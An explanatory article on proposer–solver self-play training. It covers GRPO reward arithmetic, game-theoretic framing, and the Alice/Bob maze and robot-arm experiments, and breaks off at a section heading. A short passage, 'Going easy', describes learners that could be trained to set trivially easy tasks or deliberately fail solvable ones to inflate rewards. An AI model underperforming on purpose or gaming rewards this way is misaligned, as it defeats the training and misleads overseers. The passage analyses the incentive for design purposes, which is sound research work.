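# Incentives in proposer–solver and teacher–student self-play

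## How proposer–solver training works and how to read its rewards

Proposer–solver self-play is a family of methods for training AI systems in which one learner, the proposer, sets tasks and another, the solver, attempts them. The two are often copies of each other, or a single neural network that plays both roles under different instructions. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Sukhbaatar and colleagues. OpenAI applied it to robot arms in 2021, and more recent work applies it to language models that write their own mathematics and programming exercises. The same two roles are also called Alice and Bob, teacher and student, or challenger and solver.

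The solver earns a reward for solving tasks. The proposer usually earns one for tasks that the solver finds hard but can still solve. Depending on the formulas, these rewards can give the learners opposing or shared incentives, and in some designs both could earn high rewards from tasks that teach the solver nothing.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. A policy, which is a neural network in current systems, gives a probability to each action the system could take in a given situation. The system acts, a scoring rule returns a number (the reward), and the training algorithm changes the network so that actions with above-average rewards become more likely. For a language model, the situation is a question, the whole written answer counts as one action, and the reward is commonly 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Usually,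 the model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward of those answers from each answer's reward. The difference, called the advantage, sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

In self-play, a learner's partner or opponent is itself, a copy or an earlier version. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the successes of self-play. Board games suit it well because both sides face the same problem. A single policy can play both sides if the program rearranges the position to show it from the other side (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The opponent then improves as fast as the player.

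A mathematics problem has no opponent in it. Asymmetric self-play supplies one by giving the two players different jobs and different rewards. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, lay out a typical loop, in which the solver has to predict what a short Python program will print:

1. The proposer writes a program and an input for it.
2. A verifier, here the Python interpreter, runs the program and records the true output. A data gate, which is a filter on what enters training, admits the task only if the program runs and prints the same thing on two runs.
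3. The solver reads the program and the input and predicts the output. Eight attempts give an estimate of the solve rate, the solver's chance of success on that task.
4. The solver earns 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one. The proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate.
5. The training algorithm updates both roles, and the loop begins again with a slightly different proposer and solver.

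The checking step varies most between systems. On a robot arm, the proposer can prove that a task is possible by doing it. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the proposer moves an object, and the solver then has to move it from the same start to the same end position. For arithmetic and algebra, Chen and colleagues have no independent checker in the loop and treat the solver's most frequent answer as correct.

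### Why let a learner write the tasks

In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, if a model answers a question eight times and all the answers are wrong, or all are right, each reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the network does not change. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the strength of the update as √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of right answers out of G. For eight answers, this is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when one is right and 0 when all or none are right. If the model solves a question 5 per cent of the time, all eight answers will be wrong about two times in three. On Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 problems with recorded solve rates, they calculate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong and so produce no update.

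In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for algorithms that omit GRPO's rescaling of the advantages. Under simplifying assumptions, the upper bound on the improvement from one update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. This quantity is largest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. To test selecting questions this way, they drew four times as many candidates as they needed, let the model try each one eight times and trained on those with the highest p(1 − p). With one algorithm, on a set of competition mathematics problems, final test accuracy rose from 22.8 to 24.9 per cent, and the model matched the ordinary method's best score in about a third of the training steps. The gains were a few points on small models, but they appeared with all three algorithms they tried.

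Choosing good questions requires a supply of them, and Foster and colleagues found that questions of the right difficulty became harder to find as training went on. Buying more is expensive. For a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that build training tasks for them. Several put the price of a task at between $200 and $2,000. Some would use a task only if it had been solved at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding tasks once the pass rate reached about 70 per cent. In principle, a proposer that keeps pace with the solver could replace these purchases with an endless supply of new tasks.

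Well-chosen difficulty has a limit, because even a sound task is no use to a solver that never succeeds at it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty released models with the versions from which their reinforcement learning had started. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the physics and mathematics sets. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from more often solving problems the model could already sometimes solve. In Yang's own small training run, reward raised the solve rate on a problem only after the model had found a correct answer to it.

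An intermediate solve rate does not guarantee that a task is useful for training. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that two tasks with the same solve rate can exercise different skills, and *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar et al., 2026) criticizes earlier systems on the ground that many hard problems are uninformative. A task is degenerate if it earns the proposer a reward but teaches the solver nothing.

### Zero-sum and general-sum games

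In game theory, the players' rewards in a zero-sum game always add up to zero, so whatever one gains the other loses. In a general-sum game the total can change, so both players may be able to gain. A player's best response is the policy that earns it the most reward while the other player's policy stays fixed. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

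Zhang and colleagues' example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows why these ideas need separate names. Two prisoners must each confess or lie without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's years in jail, then B's, so smaller numbers are better.

| | B lies | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A lies | 2, 2 | 8, 1 |
| A confesses | 1, 8 | 7, 7 |

Confessing is A's best response whatever B does, because A serves 1 year instead of 2 if B lies, and 7 instead of 8 if B confesses. The same holds for B. The only equilibrium is for both to confess and serve 14 years in total, although they would serve 4 in total if both lied. In a zero-sum game, every outcome has the same total payoff, so the equilibrium can't be worse for the players combined than another outcome.

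The distinction also affects whether training is guaranteed to converge. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but in general-sum games it can oscillate or cycle. So even when an equilibrium exists in theory, it takes experiments to find out whether a pair of learners reaches it.

### Reading rewards against the solve rate

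Most proposer rewards depend on the solve rate p, and so does the solver's average reward. We can therefore compare very different systems by writing both rewards as functions of p. The two roles' interests coincide where both rewards rise together and conflict where one rises as the other falls. "Interest" here means only the direction in which a role's reward increases.

If a proposer earns 1 − p and a solver earns p, their rewards always sum to 1. Subtracting a half from each reward would make the game zero-sum without changing which policies earn either player more, so the game is purely competitive. The proposer does best at p = 0, when the solver never solves its tasks. The solver learns nothing from such tasks, as the arithmetic of unanimous groups shows.

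Designers commonly respond by giving the proposer no reward when the solver always fails or always succeeds. If s is the share of the solver's actual attempts that succeed, the proposer receives 1 − s when 0 < s < 1, and zero otherwise. The rule changes nothing at s = 1, where 1 − s is already zero. At s = 0 it cuts the proposer's reward from 1 to 0, which lowers the total reward by the same amount. Both players now gain by moving away from impossible tasks, which makes the game general-sum.

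The effect reaches further than the single point p = 0, because a very hard task will often show no successes in a handful of attempts. With n attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The proposer's expected reward is therefore (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected total, counting the solver's average reward per attempt, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For eight attempts:

| Solve rate p | Proposer, pure contest | Proposer, zero at the extremes | Solver | Total, zero at the extremes |
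|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The proposer's reward now peaks at a solve rate of about 0.26. An easier task raises both roles' rewards below that rate, but above it the solver gains and the proposer loses. Just above the peak, the proposer loses less than the solver gains, and the two amounts almost match at solve rates of about one half and higher. Using 64 attempts instead of eight moves the peak down to about 0.06, which narrows the range where an easier task benefits both roles.

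Other formulas put the boundary between shared and opposed incentives at a different solve rate. Jana and colleagues reward their proposer using two curves, one that peaks at a solve rate of 0.5 and one, for deliberately harder tasks, that peaks at 0.1. They subtract half a point for a task whose solve rate falls outside a set band. On the first curve, both roles' rewards rise as the solve rate goes from 0.3 to 0.5. From 0.5 to 0.7, the solver's reward keeps rising while the proposer's falls.

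This exercise is useful even when a paper names its own game. Chen and colleagues describe their objective as "minimax", the usual term for a contest in which one side minimises what the other maximises. In their programming version, the proposer writes five tests, and the solver earns the fraction of them that its program passes. The proposer earns 1 if the program passes some of the tests but not all. The solver therefore earns 0.8 for passing four tests and 0.2 for passing one, but the proposer earns 1 in both cases, so their rewards don't conflict between the extremes.

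### Going easy

A role goes easy when it acts to raise the other role's reward. The proposer does this by setting tasks below the solver's level, which raises p and the solver's reward. The solver does it by failing tasks it could solve. Under the rule in the table, the proposer gets no reward if the solver always succeeds. If the solver fails one attempt in eight, the proposer's reward is one eighth, and the solver loses its own reward on the failed attempt.

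Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever preceded a high reward. If easy tasks or failed attempts reliably brought more reward to the role that produced them, training could make them more frequent without any plan or exchange of messages between the roles.

### What to look for in a design

The reward formula is the obvious thing to check, including any penalties at the extremes and any term that both roles receive. Its effect also depends on two other choices.

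Role credit determines which role's outputs each reward reinforces. Usually the proposer's reward acts only on the tasks it wrote, and the solver's only on its answers. A designer could instead credit both roles with the sum of the two rewards, which would train them as a team. It also matters which attempts are used to calculate the solve rate. Pu and colleagues sample eight fresh attempts to set the proposer's reward, separate from the groups of sixteen answers that train the solver.

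The remaining choice is whether the proposer and solver share weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network. In the system that Jana and colleagues built, both roles are one model under two prompts, so every update changes the same weights. *CompassPlay* uses one model for its programming experiments but two for proving theorems. Roles that share weights can still have separate rewards, with each output receiving credit only from its own role's reward, but training one role can also change the other. One comparison run in *CompassPlay* trained the shared model on the solver's reward alone, and the proposer's behaviour could still shift because its tasks came from the same network.

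## Alice and Bob in mazes: paying the proposer for the solver's time

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, built an early proposer–solver loop for agents in simulated worlds, with Alice as the proposer and Bob as the solver. They wanted to address sparse rewards. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a flag behind a closed door, it may almost never get there by random trial and error, so the training algorithm has little to reinforce.

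Their remedy mixes two kinds of training episode. In self-play episodes, Alice sets Bob a task, and the program calculates both rewards from the number of steps each took. In target-task episodes, Bob alone tries to reach the flag. They hoped Alice's tasks would teach Bob how doors, keys and switches work, so that he would need fewer attempts at the target task.

### Setting a task by doing it

Alice and Bob take turns controlling the same body, but they are separate policies with separate weights, and each is trained only on its own reward. Alice acts until she outputs a STOP action, which hands control to Bob. In the "reverse" version, Bob must return the world to the state it was in when Alice started. In the "repeat" version, the program resets the world and Bob must bring it to the state in which Alice stopped. If Alice turned on a light and opened a door, Bob must turn off the light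 and close the door in the reverse version, and turn on the light and open the door in the repeat version.

This arrangement doesn't require a way of describing tasks, because Bob only needs to know which state to aim for. Alice has just shown that this state is reachable, whereas goals drawn at random may not be. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Held, Florensa and colleagues (2017) tested a baseline that drew goals from a square 10 metres wide around a maze 6 metres wide, so nearly two-thirds of its goals lay outside the maze.

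The guarantee is strongest in the repeat version. If the same actions always have the same effects, Bob can succeed by copying Alice's actions. In the reverse version, Bob must be able to undo what Alice did, which may be much easier or harder than doing it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version for a test problem in which a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, because if Alice climbed the hill, Bob could coast back down.

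### What each role earns

Bob's reward is R_B = −γ·t_B, where t_B is the number of steps Bob takes, so Bob does best by finishing quickly. Alice's reward is R_A = γ·max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A is the number of steps Alice took. It is positive when Bob takes more steps than Alice and zero otherwise. The constant γ keeps both rewards on a similar scale to those of the target task.

Alice and Bob share a budget of t_Max steps. If Bob runs out of time, t_B is the number of steps Alice left, t_Max − t_A. The table uses the maze experiment's settings, t_Max = 80 and γ = 0.1, but its step counts are invented for illustration.

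| Task | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: Bob already knows the way | 3 | 3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Well pitched: Bob finds a roundabout way | 10 | 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Well pitched: Bob runs out of time | 10 | 70 | 6.0 | −7.0 |
| Longer than necessary: Bob runs out of time | 30 | 50 | 2.0 | −5.0 |
| Over-long: Bob runs out of time | 45 | 35 | 0 | −3.5 |

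When Bob fails, Alice's reward is γ(t_Max − 2t_A), or zero if that is negative. While the reward is positive, each extra step Alice takes lowers it by 2γ, because the step adds one to t_A and leaves Bob one fewer step to use up. Alice therefore gets the highest reward from the shortest task that Bob cannot do. Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe her optimal behaviour as finding the simplest tasks that Bob cannot complete.

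The shared budget also means that Alice earns a reward only if t_A is less than half the budget, which leaves Bob more steps than she used. So in a repeat game with predictable moves, Bob had enough steps to finish every task that earned Alice a reward.

Alice's reward lacks the penalty for a solve rate of zero that many later designs include. Suppose Bob finishes the ten-step task in 25 steps with probability p and otherwise fails. Alice's expected reward is then 6 − 4.5p, which is highest when Bob always fails and so learns nothing.

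Alice's time penalty indirectly makes up for this, because Bob can solve short tasks by chance. In a world with five possible actions, random choices reproduce a particular two-step sequence about once in 25 attempts, but a particular ten-step sequence only about once in 10 million. The shortest task Bob fails is therefore likely to be one he will sometimes solve by chance. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a short task can still require an unusual action.

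Once Bob learns to do the ten-step task in ten steps, Alice's reward for it falls from 6 to zero. She would get 5.8 for an eleven-step task that Bob still fails. If Alice's policy can find that task, training will shift the policy towards it, and the tasks will grow longer as Bob improves. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, OpenAI, Plappert and colleagues (2021) later kept the two roles but rewarded Alice for Bob's failures instead of the time he took.

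For a task of fixed length, Alice loses whatever Bob gains by getting faster, as long as Bob is slower than Alice. Across tasks, their rewards don't sum to a constant, so the game is general-sum.

### Why an equilibrium would make Bob the fastest everywhere

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that if Alice and Bob reach an equilibrium, Bob must have learned a "fast policy", one that takes the quickest way from any state to any other. Their argument assumes a world with a finite number of states, where the current state and action determine the next state. It also assumes that each policy is a table with a separate entry for every pair of current and target states, so changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Episodes must start in random states, with every state a possible start. The game must be either the repeat version or a reverse version in which going back takes as few steps as going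 out.

The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose Alice earns a positive reward on some task. Then Bob takes longer than Alice did. Alice's route shows that the task can take t_A steps or fewer, so Bob could earn more by switching to the fastest route. An equilibrium rules out any such improvement, so Alice must earn zero on every task it sets.
2. Suppose Bob is slower than necessary between some pair of states. If Alice sometimes set that task, Bob could earn more by speeding up, which an equilibrium again rules out. So Alice must never set it.
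3. Alice could, however, set that task by taking the fastest route itself. Bob would take longer, and Alice would earn more than zero. Alice would then have an improvement available, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. So there is no pair of states between which Bob is slower than necessary.

The third step of the argument overlooks the step budget, t_Max. Alice has no incentive to set a task whose fastest route takes at least half of t_Max, because she earns nothing for it however badly Bob does. The argument therefore covers only tasks with shorter routes.

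A larger gap lies between an equilibrium and what training reaches. In the third step, Alice can switch at once to a task it has never set. Reinforcement learning can't do that, because it changes a policy in small steps and strengthens only actions that the policy has tried. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that with small updates they can guarantee only that Bob is fast on the tasks Alice has some chance of setting, and that with neural networks instead of tables they can guarantee nothing.

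They trace the difficulty to Alice's objective. Alice's reward is averaged over the tasks it sets, so Alice does best by setting the single task that is hardest for Bob and gains nothing by covering the full range of hard tasks. In the reverse version, nearly one-way moves make this worse. If returning from one place takes far longer than getting there, Alice may do best by setting that task over and over, and Bob may never learn the others, even at an equilibrium.

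### What happened in training

Sukhbaatar and colleagues measured how quickly Bob learned a target task with Alice's help. They used lookup tables in the simplest world and small neural networks in the others, and averaged ten runs of each method. They counted only target-task episodes in their plots, leaving out self-play because it uses no reward from the environment.

Self-play made up 20 per cent of the episodes in the maze, 10 per cent in most of the swimming and StarCraft runs, and 1 per cent in the car problem, so leaving it out of the plots usually matters little. It matters more in one set of swimming runs that used a different training algorithm, TRPO, because self-play made up three-quarters of the steps. The agent's total experience in those runs was about four times the number plotted.

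The simplest world was a hallway of 25 states, in which the agent could move left, move right or stop, with a limit of 30 steps. Alice and Bob played the reverse version. In the test, Bob had to travel from one random state to another and stop there. This is almost the same task as the self-play, so the hallway is useful for seeing how the tasks develop but gives little evidence about whether the skill transfers.

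Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared four methods in the hallway:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning on the target task learned slowly, because early successes were so rare.
- An exploration bonus, which pays the agent more for states it has seldom visited, helped a great deal. They tried several sizes of bonus and kept the best.
- An Alice that moved left or right at random and never stopped early helped at the very start and then held Bob back.
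- A trained Alice gave Bob easy tasks at first and harder ones later. It roughly matched the exploration bonus.

The random Alice fails because a walker is typically only five or six states from its start after 30 random steps, so Bob rarely has to make a long trip. Bob's reward and training were the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of Alice's reward.

A harder world, the "Light Key" maze, contained a light switch, a key switch and a wall with a door. The agent could see only the light switch when the light was off. In the target task, the agent had to turn on the light, use the key switch to open the door, go through it and reach a flag. During self-play there was no flag, and the light was off at the start in half the episodes. Bob learned the target task quickly with the repeat version of self-play, while training on the target task alone took much longer. A random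 Alice was again a worse teacher.

In one run of the maze, Alice began by touching none of the three objects, then came to use one, then two and then all three, while taking more and more steps before handing over to Bob. An Alice that acted at random never used more than one object, and used even one much less often than the trained Alice. The reward formula predicts this pattern, although the detailed record covers only this run.

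Sukhbaatar and colleagues varied the probability that the light was off at the start of a self-play episode from 10 to 90 per cent, and found that self-play sped up learning considerably when its tasks resembled the target task and helped less otherwise. At 30 per cent, the reverse version worked well and the repeat version did poorly. The light was usually on when Alice began, so in the reverse version Bob usually had to make sure it was on again at the end, which is what the target task needs first. In the repeat version, Bob usually began with the light on and rarely practised switching it on. Alice's reward does not depend on the flag, so any resemblance between her tasks and the target comes from the world and its starting conditions.

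They also tried self-play on two standard continuous-control problems, where the agent sets forces instead of choosing squares on a grid. In one, a car was rewarded only for leaving a valley. Self-play did about as well as VIME and SimHash, two methods that reward agents for exploring, while ordinary reinforcement learning never solved the problem. In the other, a simulated worm had to swim towards green apples and away from red bombs, which were both absent during self-play. With self-play, the agent earned rewards earlier than with either exploration method and ended at about the same level as with SimHash.

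The last test used the strategy game StarCraft without any enemies. An agent controlling four workers had 200 steps, a little over three minutes, to produce as many soldiers as possible. It had to mine minerals, build a barracks and then train soldiers there. In self-play, Bob had to match or exceed Alice's stock of minerals and number of units of each kind. The agent trained with self-play learned much faster than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and finished ahead of one given an exploration bonus based on how often it had visited each game state. It also stayed ahead when Sukhbaatar and colleagues lengthened the episodes to 300 steps.

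The hallway and maze results are the best evidence for the reward itself, because they compare a trained Alice with a random one. The other results show that the whole method could compete with the exploration methods of 2017. None of the experiments tried a different formula for Alice's reward, so we can't tell how much the time penalty contributed.

### Can Alice get stuck?

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* that the method often broke down when they tried it. They wanted an agent to reach one goal from anywhere in a region, so they adapted the game to have Alice move away from the goal and stop, and Bob get back to it. They tested it in a G-shaped maze, where the agent, a point with mass, had to come within 30 centimetres of the goal.

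Self-play learned faster than training from random starting points, but then stalled. The paper reports that Bob "fails to learn to reach the goal from more than 40% of start-states". This is ambiguous, but it probably means that he succeeded from no more than 40 per cent of them, since the paper also describes the method's performance as very poor.

They gave two explanations. The first is that, in their version, Alice chose each movement from a bell curve centred on a single preferred action. Such a policy can't easily favour going left half the time and right the other half, so Alice settled on one direction. The second is that if Bob improves faster than Alice, Bob may come to beat Alice's time on every task Alice is likely to set. Alice then earns zero on all of them, so the training algorithm has no better task to reinforce.

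The numbers in the earlier table show how this could happen. Suppose Alice's policy produces tasks of 8 to 12 steps, and Bob fails those longer than nine. If Bob learns to handle ten-step tasks, Alice still earns a reward for tasks of 11 and 12 steps, and training shifts her policy towards them. If Bob learns to handle everything up to 20 steps before Alice's policy changes, she gets zero reward for all her tasks. She would earn 3.8 for a 21-step task, but her policy never produces one.

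Florensa and colleagues showed that Alice can get stuck, using an artificial Bob that could return to the goal from anywhere within a fixed radius but not from beyond it. After ten rounds of training, Alice was stopping in one small area just outside the radius. When they then enlarged the radius by hand, Alice's reward dropped to zero, but its policy didn't change. They considered making Alice more random or restarting it from scratch, but argued that neither would be enough once Bob's skills became complex, because Alice would need equally complex skills to find something Bob couldn't do.

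Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied in a footnote to their final version that the analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's policy relative to Alice's, "which is unlikely to happen in practice". They attribute the analysis to Held and colleagues, but their description fits the demonstration by Florensa and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers.

The reply is fair about the artificial Bob. Enlarging the radius by hand shows that Alice can get stuck, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also gave most of their policies a small bonus for staying random during training, which would tend to widen Alice's range of tasks when Alice's reward disappeared.

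The reply does not account for the maze result, where Bob failed over much of the maze even though he and Alice learned together and nobody enlarged anything by hand. But that experiment combined the zero-reward problem with a policy that could favour only one direction, so it doesn't show which of the two caused the failure. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had instead divided continuous movements into a handful of discrete choices, which allows a policy to favour several directions at once.

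Sukhbaatar and colleagues' results support a milder form of the objection. In the swimming problem, they plotted where Alice stopped at different stages of training and found that Alice had a preferred direction. They conceded that Alice was mostly teaching Bob to move that way, when ideally it would teach him to get from anywhere to anywhere. They suggested training several Alices and penalizing them for behaving alike.

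Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the two groups measuring different things. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested whether practice with Alice helped Bob learn one chosen task, for which a narrow set of practice tasks can be enough. Florensa and colleagues tested whether Bob could succeed from every starting point, which exposes any region that Alice neglects. Held and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to any point on command. Self-play beat training on random goals but did worse than their own method, even though their plots did not count Alice's extra steps.

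Both rival methods look directly for tasks with an intermediate solve rate, instead of rewarding an Alice for proposing them, and train on many such tasks at once. Florensa and colleagues find starting points from which the agent succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, then take short random walks from those points to reach new ones. Held and colleagues train a network to produce goals that the agent reaches sometimes but not always.

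## Alice and Bob on a robot arm: paying the proposer for the solver's failures

In 2021, OpenAI's robotics team gave Alice and Bob a simulated robot arm and a table of objects to rearrange. The team wanted a single policy that could move the objects into any layout a person might ask for. The maze work had used self-play to supplement training on a target task, but here Bob practised only on Alice's goals. The team then tested him on hand-designed tasks that were kept out of training.

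They also rewarded Alice differently, giving her points when Bob failed and ignoring how many steps either of them took. Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues (2018) had already tried a purely competitive version in *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They gave Bob 1 for reaching the state in which Alice stopped and 0 for missing it, and gave Alice 1 minus Bob's reward. Both roles had a fixed number of steps, 5 for Alice and 7 for Bob in a maze with a locked door. They reasoned that, since the two had the same abilities and nearly the same time, Bob would soon master any task and Alice would have to find another. In the maze, Alice's tasks did progress from walking around to picking up the key and then to going through the door.

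### How a game runs

In OpenAI's version, one episode goes as follows:

1. The simulator scatters objects on the table and gives Alice and Bob separate copies of the scene.
2. Alice moves the arm for a fixed number of steps, 100 in the experiments with one or two blocks and 250 in a larger experiment with varied objects. The final position of the objects becomes Bob's goal.
3. The program checks the goal. If Alice has moved nothing, or an object has fallen off the table, the goal is invalid and the episode ends.
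4. Bob tries to reach the goal from the state in which Alice started. An object counts as in place when it is within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target. Bob's limit is 200 steps per object with blocks and 600 in the larger experiment.
5. Alice sets the next goal, up to a total of five. Once Bob misses a goal he gets no more turns, and the program counts the rest as failures while Alice carries on.

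Setting several goals in one episode lets Alice build on earlier ones, for example by adding a third block to a tower of two. It also gives Bob, whose network has a memory, time to work out properties of the simulated world that stay constant during the episode.

In 20 per cent of games, Alice and Bob play against past versions of each other to keep training stable and prevent forgetting. If Alice moves on to towers and stops setting simple pushing goals, Bob may forget how to push, but an older Alice will still set those goals.

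### Points and penalties

Bob gets 1 point when an object reaches its target and loses it again if he moves the object away. He gets 5 more when every object is in place. Alice gets 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails. She loses 3 if any object ends up outside the placement area, the space that the arm can reach and the camera can see. With a single block on the table, the points for one goal are:

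| Alice's goal | Bob | Alice's points | Bob's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | No turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid | Succeeds | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Valid | Fails | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Outside the area | Succeeds | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| Outside the area | Fails | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Alice's and Bob's incentives conflict over whether Bob reaches the goal. If his solve rate on a valid goal is p, Alice can expect 6 − 5p points and Bob 6p. Alice's reward is highest at p = 0, and she isn't penalized for goals that Bob never solves.

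Alice and Bob both benefit from valid goals, because an invalid one ends the episode and with it their chance to earn more points. The 3-point penalty for goals outside the area is a weaker deterrent, since Alice still scores more when Bob fails at such a goal than when he solves an ordinary one. For a single goal, leaving the area raises her expected score only if it raises Bob's chance of failing by more than 60 percentage points.

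The total also changes with the outcome, so this is a general-sum game. *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) classifies asymmetric self-play as non-zero-sum even in a simplified form without the bonus for valid goals or the penalty. A team trained on the total in the table would prefer goals that Bob can solve, because each is worth 7 points instead of 6. But OpenAI and colleagues rewarded each role only with its own points, so the difference in totals had no effect on training.

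The rule about missed goals gives Alice an extra reason to beat Bob early. If all five goals are valid, she collects 30 points when he misses the first, 10 when he misses only the last, and 5 when he solves them all, before the discount that training applies to later rewards. After a miss, she earns 6 points for any valid goal, even one that moves a block only 5 centimetres. Alice's inputs don't include Bob's results, so her policy cannot learn to set easy goals only after a miss. The extra points may still make it harder to learn during training which goals were difficult.

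### Learning from a defeat

Alice reaches every goal before Bob tries it, so there is always a recording of at least one solution. OpenAI and colleagues used these recordings for behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to give higher probability to the actions in a demonstration. When Bob fails, the program relabels Alice's recording as an attempt to reach the state in which it ended. Bob's network then trains on both his rewards and a signal that pushes it towards Alice's actions. Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues had also trained Bob to imitate Alice, with a weight of 0.03 on the imitation signal. OpenAI and colleagues used 0.5, though with a different training algorithm.

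They limited the cloning in two ways:

- **Only failures.** Alice may have reached a state by accident or by a roundabout route, so Bob doesn't copy her on goals he can already solve. The filter is not exact. In the published pseudocode, goals that Bob never attempted because he had missed an earlier one also count as failures, and Alice's recordings of them go into his training data.
- **Only small changes.** The imitation signal stops strengthening an action once Bob's probability of taking it is 20 per cent higher than it was when the data were collected. Without this cap, cloning sometimes changed the policy so abruptly that learning became unstable.

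Alice and Bob have the same network design but separate parameters, and Alice's network receives no goal as input. Cloning therefore transfers behaviour from Alice to Bob but not from Bob to Alice.

Cloning isn't part of either reward formula, but it changes the effect of Alice's incentive. Without it, Bob would learn almost nothing from the goals that earn Alice the most points. Cloning gives him a worked solution to each of these goals. As he learns to reproduce a solution, Alice's reward for that goal falls from 6 points towards 1, and she has to find a different goal to earn more.

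### What stops Alice from setting impossible goals?

In the mazes, Alice's own steps reduced her reward, so her reward was highest for the shortest tasks that Bob failed. OpenAI's Alice has no such reason to prefer the easiest of the goals Bob fails, because she gets 6 points whether he narrowly misses a goal or it is far beyond him.

As in the repeat version of the maze game, Alice can't set an impossible goal, because she has to reach it herself from Bob's starting point. Her turn also has a fixed length, which limits how complex her goals can be. If Bob's step limit applies to each goal, as its name suggests, he has at least twice as long as she had.

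The remaining goals are possible but beyond the current Bob, and cloning makes them useful. It works less well if Alice succeeded by luck. A shove that happens to leave one block leaning against another proves that the arrangement is possible, but copying the shove may not reproduce it. Alice would keep earning 6 points for such goals after Bob had learned to match her more deliberate ones. She would have to produce them repeatedly, though, and wild shoves risk knocking an object off the table and ending the episode. OpenAI and colleagues don't report how often Alice reached her goals by accident.

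In their best set-up, they replaced Alice's points for Bob's failures with the time-based reward from the 2017 work, scaled by 0.01, and found the results "very similar". They warn that this is not a direct comparison with the older system, since they changed only the reward. They don't say whether Alice could end her turn early in that test. If her turn had a fixed length, her own time was constant and gave her no reason to look for shorter tasks. The test suggests that, once cloning is in place, it makes little difference whether Alice is rewarded for Bob's delay or for his failure. It is weaker evidence that a penalty on Alice's own time is unnecessary.

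### Tests with blocks

The team tested Bob on four tasks with one or two blocks: pushing them to a target, flipping them to show particular faces, lifting one into the air and stacking them. Bob learned all four quickly through self-play.

For comparison, they trained policies without Alice directly on a mixture of these four tasks, which should have been an advantage. A policy trained on the full mixture from the start learned nothing. The others followed a hand-made curriculum, a schedule that raises the difficulty as the policy improves:

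- Moving the targets gradually further from the blocks, and tightening the required rotation, taught the policy only to push and flip a single block.
- Raising the share of lifting and stacking goals gradually taught it none of the skills.
- Combining both schedules still did not teach it to lift or stack.

The researchers spent "a decent amount of time" improving these schedules. But the hand-made curricula came without demonstrations, whereas self-play gave Bob one each time he failed. When the team removed cloning from self-play, Bob failed all four tasks too. The experiments show that the demonstrations were necessary, but not that Alice chose better goals than a person would.

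They also don't show how much the failure-based reward contributed. To test that, one could keep the cloning and replace Alice with a policy that moves at random, as the 2017 experiments did without cloning. OpenAI and colleagues don't report such a run.

The other ablations, each removing one component, had milder effects. Without the cap on imitation, Bob learned lifting and stacking slightly more slowly and training became unstable for a while. Cloning Alice's solutions to all goals, including those Bob had solved, made flipping unstable. Setting one goal per episode instead of five made learning much slower and less steady.

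No experiment removed the games against past opponents, so the effect of those games was not measured. The nearest evidence is a grid of matches between versions of Alice and Bob saved at different stages of training. Bob solved the goals of later Alices less often, and later Bobs solved more of the goals set by any given Alice. The designers wanted this pattern, in which Bob improves against old opponents as well as new ones, but it does not show whether he would have forgotten the old goals if he had played only against the current Alice.

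Alice also set goals that the researchers had not included in their tests. Alice lifted several blocks at once, and in one case built a tower and steadied it with a joint of the arm. Cloning helped Bob eventually learn to solve such goals.

### Unfamiliar objects

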